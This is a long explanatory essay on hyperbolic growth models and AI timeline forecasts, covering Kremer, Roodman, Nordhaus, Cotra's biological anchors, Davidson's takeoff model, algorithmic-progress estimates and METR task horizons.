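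By 2020, the curve gave more than three times the actual population. Even with t₀ moved to the latest date within the margin of error, it still gives far too many people, about 33 billion in November 2026.

Growth slowed mainly because birth rates fell. Women had about five children each in the early 1960s and about 2.3 in the early 2020s. That is close to the family size von Foerster wanted, and it came about mostly without the taxes he proposed. *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the equation's failure to its lack of a resource limit. A limit would have mattered eventually, but growth slowed while most people were becoming richer and better fed. A better explanation, from *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled* (Alexander, 2019), is that people began to have fewer children than their resources could support.

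The curve could not have lasted much longer in any case. It required population growth of 4% a year by 2002, roughly the fastest natural increase any country has recorded, and 14% a year by 2020.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer explained the long acceleration with two assumptions. The first comes from the economics of ideas. A discovery costs the same to make however many people use it, and one person's use leaves no less of it for others. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and all of them benefit. The growth rate of technology, A, is then proportional to population, p:

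(dA/dt) / A = g · p

The other assumption is Thomas Malthus's, that better technology produces more people instead of richer people. Output on a fixed amount of land is A · p^α, where α is less than 1 because each extra worker adds less than the last. Population grows until income per person falls to subsistence. At that point p is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), so its growth rate is 1/(1−α) times that of technology. If 1−α is about a third, Kremer's generous estimate of land's share of output, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people. Combining the two assumptions gives

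dp/dt = [g / (1−α)] · p²

which is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1.

Kremer compared the model with population estimates going back a million years. Between the year 1 and 1950, population rose about 15-fold and its growth rate about 33-fold, from 0.056% to 1.8% a year. The match is closer from 1750 to 1950, when population rose 3.5-fold and its growth rate fourfold. The trend had long interruptions, including the Mongol invasions and the Black Death.

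He also looked at societies that had no contact with each other. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island. By 1500, the larger a region's initial population had been, the more advanced its technology was, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. This fits the theory, but five regions are a small sample, and they differed in many ways besides population, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

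The theory doesn't imply that populous countries should be rich today. Kremer's example is Belgium, which has fewer people than Zaire but can use inventions from all over the world.

Kremer's fuller model also explains why the acceleration ended. Population growth has a limit, and once technology improves faster than that limit, incomes rise. At high incomes people have fewer children, so better technology no longer produces many more inventors. Kremer considered a version by the economist Charles Jones in which each advance makes the next percentage gain harder. In that version, steady technological growth requires a growing population, and technological growth slows if the population stays constant.

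### Roodman's model with random shocks

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, studied economic output because he thought it measured the capacity to innovate better than population did. His series for gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (four million people living on $400 each) to $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The early figures are rough, and Roodman cites a widely used set of population estimates whose compilers joked that they had only occasionally made numbers up.

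A smooth hyperbola doesn't account for plagues and wars. In Roodman's model, growth tends to speed up as GWP rises, but random shocks also push it up or down and affect later growth. Among simulations that start in 10,000 BCE, output explodes by 3000 BCE in one and still hasn't by 5000 CE in others. Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 such simulations.

Starting from 2019, the median simulation reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that a simulation never reaches infinity is one in 10^69. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) still gives 2047.

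Those odds cover random shocks and errors in estimating the model's constants, but not the chance that the model itself is wrong. Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data before each date and simulating the next step. Actual GWP in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulations, which suggests that the Industrial Revolution broke with the earlier pattern. All four values since 1990 were low relative to the simulations. Roodman's smooth curve towards 2047 implies output of about $130 trillion in 2026. The actual figure is about $90 trillion, based on average growth of roughly 3% a year since 2019.

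In the model, future growth also doesn't depend on recent growth rates. A reply in the forum thread *Are we approaching the singularity?* argues that slow periods tend to follow slow periods, so four decades of relative stagnation should delay the predicted date by at least 20 to 40 years.

Roodman's stronger argument is that accelerating growth follows from ordinary economic theory. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. In the next generation, investment is four times as large, so each input rises from two units to six. Tripling them all multiplies output by nine, to 36. In Robert Solow's standard growth model, growth doesn't accelerate this way because technology improves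 at a fixed rate, however much a society spends on research.

Output can also accelerate faster than population. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that, until 1973, output per person above subsistence rose roughly in proportion to population, so total output above subsistence rose roughly with the square of population.

Roodman takes the infinity in his model as a sign that long-run growth is unstable and could go sharply up or down, not as a forecast. Innovations take time to spread, which alone would keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* similarly treats its singularity, dated to 2052 plus or minus ten years, as a change to a different kind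 of growth.

### Milestones that point to 2029

Milestone lists like Kurzweil's give a similar curve. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, took the list that Modis had compiled and Kurzweil had charted, and divided one by each gap between events to get a rate of events per year. The physicist Alexander Panov had done the same with his own list in 2003. The best fit to Modis's list was

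rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

The fit accounted for 99.9% of the variation. Panov's independently compiled list gives 2027. Kurzweil had called the pattern exponential, although his book shows a drawing of a hyperbola a few pages after the chart. The fit's date matches his 2029 date for human-level AI by coincidence, because he did not derive that date from the milestones.

People's fading memory of older events could also produce the close fit, which makes it less impressive. If each milestone on a list is about twice as close to the present as the one before, the gap after each milestone is about half the time from it to the present, and the rate is about 2 divided by that time. This is almost exactly Korotayev's equation, with the present as the singularity. Modis counted his dates back from 2000, so fading memory alone would produce a singularity around 2000, not far from the fitted date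 of 2029. Fading memory could also make two independent lists agree.

Korotayev and Panov do not expect infinite change. Korotayev interprets the date as a turning point, after which the pace of change will slow. World population growth did slow, but its rate peaked almost 60 years before von Foerster's date, so the formula would have been a poor way to predict when the slowdown would begin.

### Could AI restore the loop?

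Alexander wrote his essay after talking with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom he credits with most of its good ideas. He argues that the world economy followed a hyperbola for thousands of years because more output fed more people, who made more discoveries. Around 1960 its doubling time stopped falling. Machines had replaced much human labour, but "tractors can't invent things", he writes. A richer society could send a larger share of its people to college, but it no longer had many more people to draw on.

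A reader objected that Alexander's graph exaggerates the break by plotting time as years before 2020, and that counting back from 2100 brings the recent points much closer to a straight line. Alexander pointed to a version by Christiano that plots doubling times against the size of the economy, which avoids the problem and shows the same pattern. He and Christiano also think total output stayed on the old trend during the Industrial Revolution, but Roodman's results for 1820 to 1913 count against that.

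AI could restore the feedback loop by letting money buy more researchers directly. If the world spends a fixed share of its output on AI systems that do research, at a constant price per system, and output rises in proportion to technology, A, then the number of researchers also rises in proportion to A. In Kremer's model the growth rate of A is proportional to the number of researchers, so dA/dt is proportional to A², and growth is hyperbolic again. The acceleration comes from the growing number of AI systems, so they need not be much smarter than people.

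Alexander calls the argument very speculative and expects some other bottleneck to appear eventually. AI systems would have to do nearly all of the research, because otherwise the supply of people would still limit it. The result also depends on how quickly discoveries become harder, since a fast enough increase in difficulty would cancel the gain from more researchers.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) searched economic data, mostly for the United States up to 2014 or 2015, for signs of an approaching singularity, which he defined as growth of more than 20% a year. In his model, whether a singularity occurs depends on how easily "information capital", such as computers and software, can replace other inputs. If replacement is easy, businesses use more and more of the fastest-improving input, and growth accelerates.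 If it is hard, the slow-growing inputs limit growth however cheap computing becomes.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily capital can replace labour, and a value above 1 means that replacement is easy. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages also rise very fast, though labour's share of income falls towards zero.

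| What Nordhaus measured | Sign of a singularity | What he found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1, too uncertain to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Up almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000; 80% around 2100 | Positive |
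| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Rising, but more than a century from dominance | Positive |
| Productivity outside information technology, as a check for unmeasured gains | Rising | No broad acceleration | Negative |

Nordhaus also found that consumers were shifting their spending slightly away from the products whose prices were falling fastest, which slowed the growth of total consumption by about 0.1% a year. He concluded that the singularity "is not near".

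The two positive tests are weak evidence for a date a century away, because Nordhaus extended slow trends at a steady pace, and under the hypothesis he was testing those trends would speed up. His model also concerns AI that replaces workers across the economy, and he distinguishes it from models in which growth comes from producing more knowledge. Alexander's loop could begin in research, which employs a small part of the workforce, before capital's share of income changed much.

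The productivity test is harder to dismiss, because discoveries that transform the economy must eventually raise productivity. In Nordhaus's data, productivity had grown slowly since 1970, despite an enormous fall in the price of computing. The data end before the first large language models, so they cannot show whether AI has begun to change the trend.

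## Cotra's biological anchors: dating AI from training compute

Nordhaus searched economic data for signs of much faster growth. In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, to forecast when AI might cause such growth. She estimated when a developer could afford the computing needed to train that AI. She posted the result as *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), warning that its numbers were "very much in flux". It still became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s. Holden Karnofsky, a senior figure at the foundation, called it the most informative forecast he knew of in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, though he considered its many assumptions a weakness.

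Cotra called AI transformative if it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In an AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she described this as economic growth ten times faster than today's. The world economy grows by 2–3% a year, so transformative AI would have to raise that to 20–30% if people used it everywhere it was profitable. At those rates the economy doubles every three or four years.

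Cotra's model gives a 10% chance that someone can afford to train such a system by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### From one lifetime to all of evolution

Cotra assumed that a developer would train a single very large model with the methods of 2020. This is a brute-force approach, and researchers might find one that needs less computing, so Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a step-by-step explanation of Cotra's forecast, treats the forecast date as a soft upper limit. Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much computing it would need. She made six estimates, which she called biological anchors.

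- The lifetime anchor is the computing that a brain does from birth to age 32. Cotra's median is 10^28 FLOP, about 10,000 times Erdil's later estimate for a brain by age 30.
- Three neural network anchors are based on a model that runs about as fast as the brain and has as many adjustable parameters as today's networks of that speed. They differ in how long the model must wait to learn whether it did well.
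- The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.
- The evolution anchor counts all the computing done by the nervous systems of our ancestors since the first neurons.

Cotra raised the lifetime anchor partly because engineers' designs are often less efficient than nature's. David Schneider-Joseph discusses her estimate that machines are about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one, in *Open Thread 422* on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Dialysis machines, for example, are much less efficient than kidneys, but solar panels, another of her reference points, are more efficient than leaves. She also raised the anchor because, unadjusted, it implied that a training run the size of AlphaStar's was quite likely to produce transformative AI, yet AlphaStar only played the computer game StarCraft.

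For the neural network anchors, Cotra multiplied three quantities:

training compute = F × H × D

F is the number of operations per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. For text, that is three or four words. D is the number of training examples, which rises with the number of parameters. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This is clear almost at once when a model is predicting the next word, but might take a year when it is learning to run a company. Cotra considered H the largest source of uncertainty and let it range from one to a billion subjective seconds.

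| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None (all the anchors are much too low) | | 10% |

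For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. If neurons appeared 600 million years ago, her total implies about 5,000 operations per second for each ancestor. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that this total leaves out the computing needed to simulate the animals' world. Cotra expected that amount to be modest, because a game and the AI program that plays it currently need similar amounts of computing. Doubling the total would hardly matter on this scale, but a world rich enough for intelligence to evolve might need far more computing than a video game.

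### Scaling laws

Cotra had evidence that more computing would produce better models. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as training compute rises. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws, and a common form is

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where C is training compute and E is the loss that remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α sets how fast the rest shrinks. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an α of 0.093 in small models. At that value, ten times as much compute removes about 19% of the avoidable loss, and a trillion times as much removes about 92%.

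A developer can therefore predict a larger model's loss fairly well, but no one knows what loss a transformative model needs. Cotra used the brain to fill that gap. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* later used scaling laws instead of biology to set bounds on the compute required.

### Spending, prices and algorithms

To find out when the computing would become affordable, Cotra extended three trends.

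- Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years. It stops at 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, a limit she based on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. For the United States, that point comes in the early 2040s.
- The price of computing halves every 2.5 years and levels off after a millionfold fall.
- Better algorithms halve the computing needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

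After 2025, the yearly growth factors are 1.41 for spending, 1.32 for compute per dollar and about 1.32 for algorithmic efficiency. Multiplied together, they mean effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year.

GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The weighted average of the anchors, taken on the logarithmic scale, is just under 10^35, so the gap was about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the wait is 12 / log₁₀(g) years:

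- about 30 years at 2.5-fold a year
- about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year
- about 12 years at 10.7-fold a year

The last two rates come from a 2026 review of the forecast. The table gives the year in which effective compute, starting from GPT-3 in 2020, would reach each anchor's median.

| Anchor | Gap (orders of magnitude) | 2.5-fold a year | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5 | 2033 | 2029 | 2025 |
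| Neural network, short horizon | 9 | 2043 | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10 | 2045 | 2038 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 11.5 | 2049 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Weighted average | 12 | 2050 | 2042 | 2032 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 14 | 2055 | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 18 | 2065 | 2052 | 2037 |

The slowest rate reproduces Cotra's date. This is partly luck, because in her full model spending jumps before 2025 and all three trends eventually level off. The choice of anchor matters less when growth is fast. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 32 years apart at the slowest rate and 12 at the fastest. If the fastest rate is right, developers passed the median of the lifetime anchor in about 2025. The economy has not transformed, which counts against that anchor, though Cotra gave it only 5% of the weight.

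### Davidson's version and the 2025 update

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model of how quickly AI might take over economic work. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he estimated the compute needed for AGI by Cotra's method but also modelled AI gradually taking over AI research, which makes AGI arrive sooner. His target was AI that could profitably do every task people were paid for in 2020, after employers had spent at most a year adjusting. In his central case, training such AI would take 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. AI that could do a fifth of the work, weighted by economic value, would need about 10,000 times less. The model predicted full automation around 2040.

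In 2025 John Crox made two separate changes to the model. The first was to use the faster growth in compute and algorithms that Epoch AI had measured. The second was to lower the compute required for full automation. Crox judged that the best systems of late 2024, at about 10^27 effective FLOP, could do roughly 2.5% of AI research tasks. Extending Davidson's curve from that point gave a requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP, 5,000 times less than before.

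| Settings | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original | about 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |
| Both, averaged over three scenarios | about 2030 |

The three scenarios gave dates of the end of 2026, 2027–28 and 2035. The lower requirement brought the date forward more than the faster growth did, but it is much less certain, since Crox acknowledged that the 2.5% is hard to support with data. The lower requirement also removed the biology from the model, because it is based on what AI could do in 2024 rather than on the brain.

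### Two reviews, two sets of growth rates

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander argues that Cotra's forecast was right about most things, including the importance of compute and the boom in data centres. He argues that her main mistake was expecting algorithms to improve by 30% a year, when the real figure was 200%.

Alexander relies on Crox but gives different growth rates. Crox compares an expected rate of about 2.5-fold a year with an actual rate of about 12-fold, while Alexander gives an expected rate of 3.6-fold and an actual rate of 10.7-fold.

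The difference between yearly growth factors of 10.7 and 12 is minor, because twelve orders of magnitude take about 12 years at the first rate and 11 at the second. Both include a threefold yearly gain from algorithms. Crox multiplies this by Epoch AI's estimate that physical compute grows four- to fivefold a year, while Alexander uses 3.6-fold, which he gets by combining separate figures for spending, prices and the length of training runs.

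The expected rates are harder to reconcile. Crox's 2.5 comes from the settings of Davidson's model, in which the computing available for training grows about 1.9-fold a year and software improves about 1.24-fold. Slow improvements in hardware account for the rest. Alexander's review gives 3.6 both as the actual growth in physical compute and as the total growth that Cotra and Davidson expected. If algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, a total of 3.6 would require physical compute to grow 2.8-fold, well above either forecaster's long-run settings. The higher figure may include the jump in spending that Cotra expected before 2025, or one of the two may be a mistake. For the long run, 2.5 is the better figure because Cotra's trends give the same result.

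The choice affects how much of the error is attributed to algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall with Alexander's numbers but only a little over half with Crox's. Underestimated growth in physical compute explains the rest.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure than computing because it has no natural unit. Researchers measure it by the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to match an old one. If the old method needs 100 units of compute to reach some level of performance and the new one needs ten, the gain is tenfold.

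Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image classifiers until each matched the accuracy that the program AlexNet had reached in 2012 on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute needed to reach that accuracy had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency improved about 1.7-fold a year.

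Cotra then slowed this rate to one halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark like ImageNet, but would have to work towards a transformative model through substitutes, and might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She also wrote that she had spent the least time on this part of the model and that many readers would want to change it. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between her 1.3-fold rate and the threefold rate in Alexander's review.

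For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues published a much higher estimate in 2024. They fitted a statistical model to published results for hundreds of language models, without retraining any. They estimated a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, doubling every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year. But newer models were also larger, so some of the gain they attributed to algorithms may have come from size. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might reduce the total about tenfold.

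Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and removed recent improvements one at a time to see how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the change from an older type of network, multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold. The total stayed below 100-fold even after including other researchers' estimates for improvements that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested.

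Most of the missing gain turned out to depend on scale. The older networks, called LSTMs, improve more slowly with added compute than transformers do, so the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. It was about eightfold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. Extended to a typical budget for notable models in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, the results break down as follows:

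- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with early transformers
- 3.7-fold from a better balance between the size of the model and the amount of training data, the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022
- 2.6-fold from everything else they counted

The product is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the two largest changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters. A small error in the LSTMs' exponent would change the product greatly. The study also stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

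On this evidence, Cotra's rate was about right for small models. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain from 2012 to 2023 may have been only 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. Alexander says the ImageNet figure is low because the task was easy and researchers had already found the simple improvements, but the small scale of the training may matter just as much.

Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same efficient design, in which only part of the network processes each word. The series appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but shows no gain when compared with ordinary transformers, because it is always about twice as efficient as they are.

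Later estimates have not settled the rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from 2026, raises some of Gundlach and colleagues' figures but still finds that most individual tricks contribute little. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* compares successive versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, at equal training compute. Its few data points range from no gain to about tenfold a year, and its best guess is fourfold. The table shows how long twelve orders of magnitude would take at each rate if physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year.

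| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly factor | Years for twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3 | 18 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^16 FLOP | 1.3 | 18 |
| Hernandez and Brown, ImageNet | 1.7 | 15 |
| Ho and colleagues, with Whitfill's correction | 2.0 | 14 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 budgets | 2.1 | 14 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 | 12 |
| Qwen models, best guess | 4 | 10 |

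All of these rows assume that algorithms and computing are independent, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute. If the gain from a better algorithm grows with the size of the training run, slower growth in computing also slows algorithmic progress. Epoch AI expects spending growth to fall sharply after 2030, so a forecast that keeps multiplying by three for algorithms after that could be far too early.

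### The case against the brain comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the anchors carry no information about AI, an objection he also made to Moravec's method. Evolution and engineers design things so differently, he said, that the effort one needs can't indicate how much the other needs. He also expected the decisive advance to be a new kind of method. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 at any price, and by 1920 many people could, so a steady yearly fall in cost would have described the change badly.

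His dialogue includes a reply on Open Philanthropy's behalf. According to Alexander's 2022 summary, quoted in *Moore’s Law*, the reply was that the model already had a term for algorithmic progress and that its results were not very sensitive to that term. The first point was fair, but the second was wrong, at least over twelve orders of magnitude. Raising algorithmic progress from 1.3-fold to threefold a year, with Cotra's other long-run trends unchanged, cuts the wait from about 30 years to 16.

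Alexander's defence in 2026 is that no such change of method has occurred and that progress has followed the scaling laws. He adds that the strangest anchors cancel out, and that the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, lies near the middle, so using it alone hardly changes the date. The medium-horizon anchor is indeed within a factor of three of the weighted average. He still credits Yudkowsky with a sound reason for expecting earlier dates, which is that if deep learning were going to take until the 2050s, people would probably find something better first.

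A rejoinder posted the same month rejects the averaging. Its author imagines an economist whose growth forecast is sensible in the middle but includes the return of Christ at one end and gifts from aliens at the other. Although the extremes cancel out, a prime minister would be right to distrust the rest of the forecast. The author argues that multiplying several guesses works as a rough estimate when each guess is within a factor of two or so, and that nobody knows whether guesses about the computing done by nematodes are that close.

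The rejoinder also describes a change of method that Alexander plays down. Since 2024 developers have improved models by letting them reason for longer before they answer. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A reader replied that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, which limits the gain. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning was worth about a tenfold increase in training compute. That is one of the twelve orders of magnitude, or about a year's growth at the faster rate, so the estimate supports Alexander.

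The success of scaling since 2020 shows that more effective compute keeps producing better systems, which supports only part of Cotra's model. It doesn't show that these systems become transformative at 10^35 FLOP, and so far only the lowest anchor has been tested at all.

### One or two decisive numbers

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had a different objection. He thought Cotra's model, despite its many parts, depended almost entirely on Moore's law continuing. If computing gets cheaper for long enough, a developer can eventually afford any of the anchors, including a rerun of evolution. He also mentioned in passing that the forecast for algorithms was based on a single paper about image classifiers.

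Alexander replies that every forecast rests on background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth, and that calculating a date from them is still useful. He concedes Nostalgebraist's general point, because one weak parameter did spoil the result, though it was the one mentioned in passing.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* had pointed out the same imbalance. Cotra spent most of her time on the distribution of training requirements, which spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little on the trends used to convert those requirements into a date. At 2.5-fold growth, moving from the medium-horizon anchor to the long one delays the date by about six years. Raising the growth rate to 10.7-fold brings the date forward by 18 years.

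Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, identified the technical flaw in 2022. Cotra used a probability distribution for the training requirement but single values for the price of computing and the rate of algorithmic progress. She therefore treated the model's least researched inputs as certain, and the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect. Letting algorithmic progress alone vary between, say, 1.3-fold and threefold a year would have made those early dates much more likely.

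### Why a corrected date of 2030 proves little

Alexander notes that with Crox's changes, the model gives 2030, which "matches the current vibes". He is impressed that correcting two of Cotra's parameters produces a forecast that would have seemed prescient six years later. But 2030 is only what people now expect, so matching it can't show that the model is right.

The agreement isn't independent either. AI's rapid improvement after 2020 led people to expect AGI sooner, and it is also reflected in Epoch AI's growth rates and in Crox's judgment of what AI could already do. Any model that takes these as inputs will move towards the same dates, whether or not its account of the brain is correct. Epoch AI's numbers alone gave 2034, although Alexander describes the result as Davidson's model with those numbers. The rest of the shift came from replacing the training requirement, the part Cotra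 had taken from biology.

The model can also produce early dates in other ways. By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to 2040. A reader quoted by Astral Codex Ten pointed out that she listed about five reasons for the change, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. Another forecaster recalls adjusting the values in her original spreadsheet to match their own views and getting a median of about 2030. If AGI arrived around 2030, someone who had entered those values in 2020 would deserve credit for choosing them, since the same spreadsheet also produced 2050 with different values.

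Cotra's forecast isn't wrong yet, either. She was predicting economic growth of 20–30% a year, whereas most people who now forecast AGI in 2030 mean a system that can do most cognitive work. A forecaster could expect AGI in 2030 but growth that fast only in the 2040s, because factories and power stations take time to build.

Cotra's framework has stayed in use longer than its biological anchors. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) still described a model that predicts when effective compute will reach a required level, but the forecasters set that level from METR's time horizons.

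## Task horizons and AI 2027: extending the capability curve itself

In 2025 METR's time horizons let forecasters avoid Cotra's question of how much computing a transformative AI system would need. They could leave computing out and extend a curve of what AI systems had done, as Russell and Norvig had with chess ratings. They still had to choose a threshold, and METR's tasks cover a much smaller part of human ability than the word "intelligence" suggests.

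### From task times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, nearly all related to software. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. A typical one-hour task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, given only examples. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

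The calculation has three steps.

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The people averaged about five years of relevant experience, and their attempts came to 2,529 hours. Researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that nobody had been timed on.
2. An AI model attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
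3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, so that the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. A factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86, which gives these values for a model with a two-hour horizon:

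| Time a person needs | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 99% |
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 10 hours | 20% |

The horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

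A task's length in human time depends on who does it. METR timed people who had never seen the project, as a new hire or freelancer would be timed. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems, and the AI systems' results matched the contractors' times. Measured in maintainers' time, the horizon would be 5 to 18 times shorter. If horizons double every four months, they would then reach the same threshold 9 to 17 months later.

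### Two task suites and a correction

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. The doubling time is more certain than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together.

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of the results, in minutes, as they stood before a later correction.

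| Model | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

The older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, and the one since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. The choice of tasks therefore accounts for part of the apparent speed.

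On 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error in how it fitted the curves, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. After the correction, METR estimated horizons of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Comparing these with the 320 minutes in the table would mix two methods and give a misleading doubling time.

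The original trend correctly predicted that task horizons would keep growing, but in one test so far its forecast was too low by a factor of about two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a task horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. With a doubling time of 207 days, the trend predicts about 150 minutes by late November, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. METR estimated that model's horizon at 320 minutes, and even the low end of the confidence interval, 170 minutes, was above the forecast.

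### When would AI do a month of work?

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that AI's time horizon would reach a month of work, about 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting the same calculation from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes gives earlier dates.

A working month is 10,020 minutes, about 31 times as long as 320 minutes, so a 320-minute horizon must double about five times to reach it. Five doublings take a little over 14 months at 89 days each, 20 months at four months each, and 32 months at 196 days each. An 80% horizon five times shorter needs another 2.3 doublings.

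| Doubling time | One month at 50% success | One month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (since 2024) | February 2027 | September 2027 |
| Four months | July 2027 | May 2028 |
| 196 days (since 2019) | July 2028 | October 2029 |

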